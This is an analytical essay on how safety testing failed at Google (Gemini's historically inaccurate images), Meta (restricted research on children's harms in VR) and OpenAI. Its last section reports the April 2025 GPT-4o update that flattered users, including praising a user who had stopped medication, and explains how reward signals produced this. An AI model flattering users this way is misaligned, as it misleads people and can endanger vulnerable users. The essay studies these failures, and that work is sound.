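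The original mislabelling also involved a gap in testing. Two former employees who had worked on the technology told the Times that Google had trained it on too few photographs of Black people, and had missed the problem because it asked too few employees to try the feature before release. They did not blame fear for the failure. Some years later, according to another person who worked there, staff testing Google's Nest security camera found that it mistook some Black people for animals, and the company hurried to fix it before customers had access. Google's employees were therefore able to find a very embarrassing racial fault, report it and get it corrected, at least when it was one the company already dreaded.

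Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, connected this history to Gemini in an essay for Time. She argued that the developers had guarded against Gemini showing too many white people because they foresaw that this would recall the gorilla incident and cause a public relations disaster. She said they had not worked through other foreseeable uses, such as requests for historical scenes. Mitchell was not at Google when it built Gemini and had a grievance against the company, which had fired her, but Raghavan's account of the cause is close to hers.

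Some testimony also suggests that Google's testers looked hard for the error they knew about. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised a Wired investigation in which a former employee described tests of the image generator before its safeguards were in place. In those tests, the word "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. Testers asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to stop users from generating people at all, but Google launched the tool with people included.

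This is the most useful evidence about the testing itself, even though it comes second-hand from one former employee. It shows testers raising a racially sensitive failure that was very uncomfortable to report, so a general fear of mentioning race cannot have silenced the whole team. If fear was responsible, it must have been a narrower fear of saying that Gemini treated white people wrongly.

### The claim that staff were afraid

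Several publications made that narrower claim within about a month of the pause. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) asked why nobody at Google had pointed out the problem during development. Its answer was partly that Google's culture discourages employees from making politically incorrect observations, and partly that speaking up was futile. It conceded that some employees may have spoken up and been ignored.

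Solana wrote that almost everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear". He described an engineer who put pronouns on his corporate profile against his wishes because he feared retribution. Another employee, told by his manager that promotions would focus on people of colour, replied "Sounds great" out of fear. A product manager said he leaned right politically, "but I've got a career". Block and Reingold quoted a former employee who spent each day at Google "policing my own actions and language".

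Quillette and The Free Press both gave prominence to James Damore, a software engineer whom Google fired in August 2017 after he circulated a memo to colleagues, "Google's Ideological Echo Chamber". Damore argued that the company's left-wing bias had made some ideas "too sacred to be honestly discussed", criticised discrimination intended to raise the number of women in technology, and suggested that differences in men's and women's interests might partly explain why there were so few. Google said it fired him for advancing harmful gender stereotypes. Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google's investment arm, told The Free Press that the firing emboldened those at Google who wanted to push a more open ideological agenda.

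Damore's firing could have affected a Gemini tester who shared none of his opinions, because it was the kind of story that, in Morrison and Milliken's account, spreads fear. A bug report that Gemini draws too few white people might sound to a suspicious colleague like something Damore would have written. The tester could reasonably decide to let somebody else file it.

But Damore's memo was about hiring and company culture, and he lost his job more than six years before Gemini's pictures appeared. Google had since also parted with Gebru and Mitchell, who criticized it from the opposite political direction. An employee who had watched all three leave might have concluded that it was dangerous to say anything about race or sex, but the testers in Wired's account did raise race.

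The testimony about a culture of fear also has weaknesses. Solana's article is openly partisan and calls Google's diversity work "woke lunacy". His sources were employees eager to talk about what was wrong with the company, and he acknowledged that most of Google's staff seem happy. Maguire worked in investment and left in 2019, and Google's investment arm called his claims about its hiring and promotions baseless. David Kiferbaum, another named witness in The Free Press, was a business manager. He described pressure to recruit minorities after Damore's firing, which concerns hiring rather than product tests.

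A declared political view does not make a report false, and employees who feel unable to speak at work have obvious reasons to ask for anonymity. Some conservatives at Google quite likely censored themselves, but Solana does not connect this to the pictures. He quotes nobody who noticed a fault in Gemini's pictures and decided not to mention it, or who wanted to test requests for white historical figures and decided against it. His sources also applied "culture of fear" to many other problems, including the company's lack of innovation and employees' reluctance to challenge cumbersome procedures.

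Some outsiders described a fear that belonged to the company rather than to employees worried about their careers. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, accused Google of being timid because it was scared of bad press. A company that dreads another gorilla incident may tell its engineers to push hard in one direction, and they may follow that instruction willingly. Stratechery also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who thought Gemini was behaving exactly as instructed.

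### A warning before the launch

Solana also writes that people close to the project told him someone had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that the team knew its system made even harmless results worse. This fits awkwardly with his first claim because, if true, at least one person was not too frightened to speak, and Google released the tool anyway.

Solana did not report who gave the warning, whether it was in writing, or whether it reached the executives who approved the release. Those details matter because a busy product manager can easily set aside a remark that the pictures seem too varied, but not twenty historically inaccurate pictures of German soldiers. He also wrote that colleagues from other teams had tried to help with Gemini but that their attempts were lost or ignored, which leaves it unclear whether their information ever arrived.

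The account of Wired's investigation also points to an overruled warning, but about the opposite error. The testers who worried about stereotypes of dark-skinned people wanted Google to leave people out of the tool. If the product team had agreed, the tool would not have produced images of Black German soldiers. Android Authority suggests that Google overcorrected in response to the testers' feedback. This is plausible, and if so, the late changes needed another round of tests when the testers had already asked for more time.

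### Launch pressure and optional tests

Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous source, described as a former high-level employee, on how Google launched its AI products. Much of the interview concerns an overruled risk review, but this appears to be the 2023 review of Bard, so it is not evidence that anyone overruled a review of the image tool. The source's description of Google's usual practices is more relevant. The source said that teams working on generative AI and on fairness reported to different leaders and did not have to work together, and that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test for fairness.

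The reviews sounded haphazard. Employees submitted products through an online form, which had no alerts and set no deadline unless someone specified that a launch was coming. Some reviewers had no technical background. Google replied that these claims were old, came from a single former employee, and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

Solana's sources similarly described teams that rarely worked together, and said the image team had not used policies that Google's search staff had developed over many years. This account of isolated teams is probably the most credible part of both articles, because they appear to have different sources and the point does not depend on either outlet's politics.

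Fox Business's source also said that employees get promoted for launching products. This gives employees a career reason to skip a test even if nobody would punish them for running it. A tester who spends a month looking for faults may delay the launch and get no credit, while a colleague who ships the product gets promoted. To outsiders, the skipped tests can look like a result of fear, but a promise not to retaliate would not change this incentive.

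Others blamed haste more directly. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably had not had the resources to solve it in the time available, though he was guessing from outside the company. Brin, who was inside it, said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024), Google had carried out several internal reviews before adding pictures of people, but had not tested all the ways the feature might produce unexpected results. No company tests every possibility, so this does little to explain why Google missed such an obvious problem.

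### Could everyone have missed it?

Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, thought that the historical pictures had probably surprised Google. Silver disagreed, arguing that drawing Vikings or ice hockey players is a basic use of such a tool, so Google should have predicted the result.

Simple arithmetic supports Silver. If only one in a hundred ordinary requests is for a person whose race is clear from history or context, a tester who tries 200 ordinary requests has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of making at least one such request. The chance that ten such testers all miss it is about two in a billion. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but even at one in a thousand, at least one of the ten testers would make such a request about 86% of the time.

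The calculation assumes that testers make the same sort of requests as users, but safety testers often don't. They may work through a list of known dangers, such as violence, nudity, real people and racial stereotypes, and can make thousands of requests without asking for a picture of a Viking. A tester checking whether "a doctor" produces only white men will count a varied set of pictures as a pass. Google could therefore have tested a great deal, including for racial bias, and still have missed the fault.

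If Google's employees played freely with the tool before its release, some of them almost certainly saw strange historical pictures. They may have reported the pictures to no effect, as Solana's sources suggest, assumed that the team already knew, or kept quiet because the subject was awkward. Bug reports and test lists from January 2024 would do much to show which of these happened, but Google has not published them.

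### Which steps failed

The strongest evidence is for a failure in the choice of tests. Raghavan's admission that the tuning did not account for some cases, Brin's remark about testing and Mitchell's analysis all suggest that Google had no adequate test for requests where showing a variety of people was wrong. None of the three was neutral, and Raghavan and Brin had an interest in calling the problem an oversight. Still, Google's staff were working through test cases soon after the pause, as one would expect if the test had simply been missing.

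The evidence that the decision-makers disregarded what they heard is weaker. The warning about too much diversity comes from Solana's unnamed sources, and the request to leave people out comes from a former employee cited by Wired. If both accounts are right, the product team heard both objections and released the tool anyway. It is unclear whether the senior managers who approved the launch had heard either.

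Almost nothing is public about the steps in between. No published record shows whether a tester requested a historical image and got a bad result, or whether anyone who did softened the finding in writing or mentioned it only in conversation.

Fear of career consequences is a more plausible factor here than in the case of Bard, because employees had a well-known example of a colleague who lost his job after criticising diversity policy. But the failure can be explained without it. Google had spent nearly nine years dreading one racial error and was hurrying to catch up with a competitor, so it could easily have overcorrected and tested only for that error. Fear of career consequences may have led fewer people to object, or made them less insistent.

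Google's later changes dealt mainly with testing. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 message to employees, Pichai said the company was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red teaming. A standard requirement also spares individuals from having to propose awkward tests. Pichai added that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He presumably did not intend to discourage testers, but one who finds that a product draws one race badly could take that as a reason to say nothing.

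## Meta's research on children in virtual reality, 2021 to 2026

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave Congress internal documents about the harm the company's products did to teenagers. Senator Richard Blumenthal described the documents at a hearing on 9 September 2025, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). He said Facebook's own researchers had called Instagram a "perfect storm" that worsened addiction, eating disorders and depression, and had found that it made body image problems worse for one in three girls. Two years after Haugen, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that teenagers had harmful experiences on Instagram at an alarming rate and that the company's top leaders knew.

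In both disclosures, researchers had chosen to study a sensitive subject and had recorded the results plainly, so neither described a testing gap. If Béjar is right, the executives also knew about the problem. At the 2025 hearing, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that the company, by then renamed Meta, had responded to Haugen by making this kind of research much harder to do.

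Sattizahn and Savage had both worked on Meta's virtual reality headsets. A headset covers the user's eyes and ears and shows a three-dimensional world, where the user moves a virtual body among other people, often strangers. Sattizahn studied harmful behaviour by users, and Savage studied the safety of young users. They were among six current and former employees who filed a disclosure with Congress and two federal regulators, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025).

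Their evidence is more direct than anything available about Google. Both testified under oath about specific studies they wanted to do and the company stopped or changed, and the group gave Congress thousands of pages of documents. But both are critics of Meta, which dismissed Sattizahn in 2024, and the senators who questioned them were openly on their side. Meta said the group had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative.

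### The rules after Haugen

Ten senators described Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" in a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). The protocol required extra review before research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. Researchers also received guidance not to ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, the subject of Haugen's best-known documents.

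According to the news report *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, Meta also suggested two ways to make sensitive research less risky. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, would protect their messages from "adverse parties". They could also write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "not compliant" and "illegal".

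Meta told The Washington Post, which broke the story, that it had changed the rules to keep research accurate and ensure that product teams used the findings. Savage responded in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that research leaders and her assigned lawyer had given her other reasons: to protect researchers if their work leaked and to "mitigate risk" to Meta. An internal document explaining the changes partly supports her account, since it said that Meta had to balance its culture of openness against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research.

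The rules seem to have tightened over time. Savage moved to Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, in January 2022. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said she did not believe that in 2023 she could have published her reports from the first half of 2022. This comparison is useful because the researcher, the employer and the subject stayed the same.

Sattizahn told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta also changed how results reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Before Haugen's disclosures, Sattizahn had prepared slides for meetings in which Zuckerberg reviewed subjects such as safety on Facebook Marketplace. Afterwards, managers said only that work had gone "up the chain", and explained that they did not want a record of Zuckerberg reviewing sensitive information. If this is accurate, the files would not show whether Zuckerberg had overruled a warning or never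 received it.

### How a study got smaller

Meta assigned Savage a lawyer who reviewed everything she wrote for anyone other than her manager. She wanted to find out which harms children experienced in virtual reality, how often, and what might prevent them, but she says she was told not to investigate the harms. She turned instead to public reviews in Meta's app store, where users complained about unsupervised children and one called the platform a "pedophile kingdom". Such reviews are good evidence that a problem exists, but they cannot show how common it is.

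Meta replied that it had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that nobody had alleged a blanket ban or a complete absence of research. She said that an approved study was not necessarily carried out, and that the number of approvals did not show what researchers could ask or report. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) added that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies, under the restrictions they were complaining about.

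Both sides may be right about the ban, because a company can have no written ban and still make a study impossible to finish before the launch. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, in what it called Project Salsa, and Savage needed to interview children aged 10 to 12 for it. She says that she had to request special permission, that her lawyer took several months to work out how she could get it, and that the lawyers never gave it.

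Lawyers could also let a study go ahead with different questions. At the hearing, Blumenthal read from messages that The Washington Post had published. In one, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to word a question so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". In another exchange, the lawyer asked the researcher whether he had directly asked adults if their children used the headsets. He had not, and the lawyer replied, "Okay. That's great".

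Meta said the lawyer was helping the researcher keep to the study's approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about users under 13. That may be true of this study, but Savage noted that researchers ordinarily record what an adult says about a child who is not in the room, and that a company worried about underage users would want that information. These messages are among the best evidence in the case because they were written at the time and Meta disputed only their meaning, not their wording.

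Sattizahn testified that after a study, lawyers went through reports with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Researchers had to delete the underlying data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy, so a finding removed from the report was soon lost. Lawyers also required that outside contractors collect the data, and he says they told him this was so the contractors could erase anything too sensitive.

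The company also limited who could read a report. Savage once asked a Facebook researcher about bullying and received a thorough review of the evidence, with a request not to share it or say where it came from. A product team building a blocking tool for headsets could have used that review.

Meta denied that its lawyers had such powers. It said that they offer advice, that research leaders decide which studies to pursue, and that lawyers never edit results. Savage says that she and many colleagues saw lawyers approve and reject studies and edit reports, and that research leaders repeatedly told her team to defer to them. Meta and Savage contradict each other on whether lawyers edited results. Their accounts of who decided could both be formally accurate, because if managers always follow a lawyer's advice, the lawyer decides in practice. Sattizahn testified that his manager once told him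 he might well be right, but that they had to listen to the lawyers anyway.

### What the survey found

Some sensitive research still went ahead. The figures in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) appear to come largely from a survey that Sattizahn launched in January 2023 among adults and minors who used Meta's headsets. In it, 44% of users reported experiencing some harm in virtual reality in the previous three weeks. Rudeness was the most common kind (39% of users), followed by people entering their personal space (19%), racism (17%) and physical sexual advances by one virtual body on another (14%). Of those who reported harm, 70% said it happened in apps meant for socialising.

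Women fared worse than men on several measures:

| Reported experience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 26% | 14% |
| Verbal sexual advances | 23% | 9% |
| Other sexually inappropriate behaviour | 17% | 7% |
| Anxiety or stress because of harm | 47% | 23% |
| Embarrassment because of harm | 39% | 17% |

The headline figure should be read with care because it counts rudeness as harm, and rudeness is common wherever strangers meet. The statement gives neither the sample size nor the method Meta used to choose participants. If the survey reached only 50 women and 50 men, a gap as large as the one between 23% and 9% would arise by chance about one time in twenty, but with 500 of each it almost never would. People who had had a bad experience may also have been more willing to answer.

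The figures do not show how often children suffer these harms, because the statement does not separate minors from adults. Other numbers from the hearing are even less reliable. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited research in which 36% of users reported unwanted sexual advances often or every time they used virtual reality. Sattizahn, speaking from memory, said about 10 to 20% of users experienced sexual harassment. Savage testified that most people she met in virtual reality sounded younger than 13, but she was describing her own visits, not a representative sample.

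Meta's response to the survey is more revealing than the exact percentages. Sattizahn says the company told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem, without naming Meta. He says a lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm from future surveys. He objected that this would make it harder to stop the harm, and he recalls her answer as "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it". If his account is right, Meta created a gap in its safety testing by ending a test that had found harm. Later surveys could not have shown whether a new safety feature reduced users' distress or increased it.

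### Project Horton

Many of Meta's protections for children depend on knowing who is a child. Parents can supervise a teenager's account, for instance, only if it is registered to a teenager. According to an internal document quoted in the senators' letter, 57.5% of teenagers on Meta's headsets lie about their age. Savage also found that parents often set up the headset with their own details, partly because they did not want Meta to have their child's.

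She therefore proposed a study of better ways to determine users' ages, called Project Horton after a Dr. Seuss character. One idea was to estimate age from measurements a headset can take, such as the distance between the pupils. The researchers would have asked users and parents what they considered acceptable, since such measurements raise privacy problems. Savage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta's chief technology officer approved the project, that it received more than $1 million, and that the company then cancelled it without explanation.

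Savage believes that Meta feared what better age data would show. American law requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13, and Meta says it removes underage users when it finds them. Better data would have forced it to close many accounts, reducing its number of active users. Savage also said that, as far as she knew, only Zuckerberg could have overruled the technology chief. She inferred this from the company's hierarchy and did not claim to have seen an order from him.

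Meta said that leaders of the Reality Labs research team dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and planned to ask headset users to confirm their dates of birth. Savage replied that Meta had released the parental tools before it approved Horton, so they could not have been a new reason to cancel it. Asking for birth dates also could not replace the study, which she had proposed because users give false ones. Her timeline considerably weakens Meta's explanation but does not prove her own, since managers sometimes cancel expensive projects for poor reasons.

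### The interview in Germany

Meta stopped selling its headsets in Germany for two years because of a dispute about user data. After sales resumed in 2022, Meta asked Sattizahn's team to study safety there. Managers never explained why, and he assumed they wanted a record showing that the product was safe.

In April 2023, Sattizahn and a second researcher interviewed a German mother and her teenage son, according to a Washington Post report reposted by LeadingAge Ohio. The son said that people in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Their mother had not known this. Sattizahn testified that Meta tried to cut the questions short during the interview, but that the mother urged her son to continue.

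The two researchers say their boss then ordered them to delete the recording and all written notes of what the boy had said. Meta's internal report on the study said German parents and teenagers feared grooming by strangers. It left out the boy's statement that this had happened to his brother.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied these events. It said that any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's verifiable consent from children under 13. Sattizahn replied that the law did not apply because the researchers had not interviewed the younger child or collected anything that identified him. He added that the child's mother had consented in any case.

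The legal question is harder than either side suggests. European law protects information about a person even when someone else supplies it, and a recording of a family at home could identify a child who never speaks. The mother's consent helps Sattizahn's case, but whether it was enough depends on what she agreed to. Privacy law does not explain why the report omitted the allegation. Meta could have deleted the recording and still written that one participant described a sexual approach to a younger sibling, without identifying anyone.

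### Records that would settle the disputes

Most of these disagreements are about events that should have left a trail inside the company.

| Dispute | Records that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did lawyers advise or decide? | Proposals submitted under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reason for each rejection and the name of the person who made it |
| Did lawyers edit results? | Successive drafts of the reports, with comments and a record of who changed what |
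| What did the almost 180 studies cover? | A list of them showing the questions, the participants' ages and whether each study was finished |
| Why did Project Horton stop? | The approval, the cancellation and the messages between them |
| Why did the researchers delete the German interview? | The order to delete it, the mother's consent form and any legal advice from the time |

The senators asked for some of this in September 2025, including every proposal about minors under the protocol and the reasons for any rejection, and gave Meta until 15 October. Six months after the request, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg that the company had still not fully answered or handed over the documents. Meta could clear up the matter, so its general denials deserve less weight the longer it withholds the records. Withholding them does not prove the allegations, though, because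 companies facing lawsuits rarely volunteer internal papers.

### Why ignorance can pay

Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers told him dozens of times that certain data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would then show that Meta knew about the harm. If the lawyers did say this, they were concerned about liability. People who sue over a dangerous product have a stronger case if they can prove the manufacturer knew of the danger, and the best proof is usually the manufacturer's own research.

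Meta's opponents have used one of its earlier studies against it. According to court filings cited by Grassley and colleagues, Meta designed an experiment in late 2019 that found less anxiety, depression and loneliness among people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. In December 2020, senators asked Meta whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls was associated with more signs of depression or anxiety. Meta answered "No". The plaintiffs now cite the study as evidence that the company misled Congress. The contradiction is not complete, because the study covered users in general and the senators asked about teenage girls, but the plaintiffs could not have cited the experiment if Meta had never run it.

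Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a product seriously harms children. If it does, lawsuits will cost the company $20 million as long as nobody can show that it knew. A study costing $1 million would reveal the harm. The company could then repair the product for $60 million, mostly in lost users, and pay $5 million for past injuries. Or it could change nothing and pay $100 million, because the plaintiffs could now prove that it knew. Its expected costs are:

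- no study: 0.5 × 20 = $10 million
- a study, followed by repairs if needed: 1 + 0.5 × (60 + 5) = $33.5 million
- a study, but no repairs: 1 + 0.5 × 100 = $51 million

The least expensive choice for the company is not to investigate whether children are being harmed. Their injuries add to its costs only to the extent that someone sues over them.

The result depends on ignorance reducing the company's liability. If a court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the first option would cost 0.5 × 100 = $50 million, and running the study and repairing the product would be cheapest. Courts can sometimes do this, but the plaintiffs have to show that the ignorance was deliberate. A lawyer's message about how to keep parents from mentioning young children could help them show this.

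Avoiding research also has drawbacks for a company. One that does no safety studies looks careless, and Sattizahn thinks Meta allowed some partly to create a paper trail. A researcher whose finding is deleted still remembers it and may later testify. Meta therefore had reasons to permit safety research while steering it away from the most damaging questions. This would explain why it approved almost 180 studies but refused the ones Savage wanted.

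### The 2026 trials

In a Los Angeles trial early in 2026, a 20-year-old woman said that near-constant use of Instagram and YouTube since childhood had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting young users. According to one, the company had to attract children before their teens to "win big with teens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to a rival app, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

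On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury also found the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury was not unanimous. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict.

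The verdict supports the first half of the liability argument, that knowledge increases a company's liability, because the jury held the companies' knowledge against them. It gives less support to the idea that safety research in particular is dangerous to have, because the two documents about young users came from efforts to win customers, which no company is likely to give up.

A larger case opened in federal court in Oakland in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the harm from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On 26 August, about a week into the trial and before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).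 The settlement equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Under the proposed settlement, Meta will also change Facebook and Instagram, for example by capping children's daily use and stopping notifications during school hours. It promised "robust" measures to determine users' ages, the subject Savage had wanted to study for headsets in Project Horton.

Much of the best-known evidence against Meta, including Haugen's documents and the 2019 experiment, dates from before the company changed its research rules. The trials and the $17 billion therefore do not show whether the new rules would protect it against claims about products launched since. A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude from the events of 2026 either that it should act on what its research shows or that it should do less research.

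### When a legal strategy makes employees afraid

Legal caution can leave a gap in safety testing even when nobody is afraid. A company's lawyers may politely refuse a study that could produce evidence of harm, and the researcher may accept this and work on something else. The witnesses describe both legal caution and fear at Meta. Savage said that when she was told not to investigate the harms to children, she was also "made to feel I was risking my job" if she pressed the matter. She did not describe an explicit threat.

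Sattizahn went further and told the senators that lawyers had threatened both their jobs. The words he quoted are more ambiguous. He said a lawyer had asked whether he would want to testify in public if the research got out. In his written answers, he said that lawyers described following their advice as a researcher's only way to avoid "negative outcomes". The lawyers may have meant this as a threat, or as a fair warning that researchers can end up in court if their reports leak. An employee who depends on the same company for a promotion may find it hard to tell the difference.

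Sattizahn's case could also have frightened his colleagues. Senator Charles Grassley told the hearing that a March 2023 performance review rated Sattizahn above expectations, that in October he told his superiors Meta was breaking the children's privacy law, and that Meta fired him six months later. The order of events is suspicious but does not establish why Meta fired him. Sattizahn testified that other researchers who shared his concerns had left or stopped speaking up because they feared losing their jobs.

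The legal strategy could produce this fear even if no lawyer intended it. Once a company labels a subject as sensitive, a researcher who wants to study it has to ask for an exception, and so becomes known as someone who creates risk. The review takes months, while managers expect quick results and, according to Sattizahn, judge even safety work by whether it makes people use the product more. In the tester's calculation, the lawyers' control both lowers the chance that speaking up will change anything and raises the expected penalty, so it becomes hard to tell whether researchers stay silent because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is futile.

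Fear was probably not the main reason the studies described at the hearing did not happen. Savage proposed Project Horton and got it approved, but it still did not go ahead. Sattizahn objected to removing his survey questions but had to remove them anyway. Braver researchers would have faced the same lawyers and managers. Some warnings also reached senior people who disregarded them. Sattizahn says that when he asked in 2022 why Meta was letting teenagers into its main virtual reality app despite the researchers' concerns, a research director told him it would greatly increase use.

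Before lowering the minimum age to 10, Meta studied whether the headset was suitable for children but, according to Savage, did not study whether the content was. Fear of career consequences would explain that gap, but legal caution or a hurry to attract younger customers would explain it just as well.

Fear matters more for the studies that nobody proposed. A researcher who has seen colleagues lose these arguments may leave bullying out of a study plan, or write "some negative experiences" before any lawyer asks for that wording. The rejected proposals that the senators requested would not reveal this self-censorship. A better measure would be the number of proposals on sensitive subjects that each research team submitted before and after the rules changed. If that number fell sharply while the lawyers' approval rate stayed the same, researchers had probably begun to censor themselves.

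## OpenAI's flattering chatbot update, 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had started to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. As with Bard, the company had gone ahead with the release after employees voiced doubts. But OpenAI also described the checks it had run, so outsiders can see what each one missed.

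Researchers use the term sycophancy for this fault, in which a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Examples ranged from funny to alarming. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a user who wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

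### How training produced the flattery

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review dated 2 May, explains how the company trains its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores them, for instance on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

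Changes that are harmless alone can do this in combination. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. Two changes each add 15 percentage points to that share. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, about 0.73 to 0.64, so an engineer who tested them separately would see nothing wrong. With both, thumbs ratings count for 50%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

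### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. By Sunday the company saw that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued on Tuesday, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

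The restored version dated from late March and was also too flattering, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an older version and lose its gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over the spring and summer.

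### Automated tests and user trials

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version through fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. A sincere user with a bad business plan would not have triggered them. OpenAI used adversarial testing for its most advanced models and for risky new features, but it expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

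OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour prohibited sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the release process.

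OpenAI next tried several versions on a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. A version that employees called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

These trials were badly suited to finding sycophancy because they measured how much people liked the answers, and people like flattery. They were also not independent of the training, since OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up data for both. An answer that earned undeserved approval in training would probably earn it again in the trial.

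Averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated, from a sample of conversations, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 users, that would be seven people. Even if the update had harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly have changed.

### The experts' doubts

The third check was an informal one that the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced employees talk to each new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on subjective impressions alone, when the tests and trials were positive. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we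 missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, wrote that the biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks because of the numbers.

A manager could reasonably hesitate to stop a release just because testers feel it is slightly off. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers express unease about 90% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about an 11% chance of being seriously faulty (0.045 ÷ 0.425), so it is probably fine. But good ratings from users should not have reassured anyone about flattery, and an 11% risk would justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI's description of its choice leaves out the option of delaying the release to find out what the testers had sensed.

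Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more specific account in an article first published in The New York Times in November 2025, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

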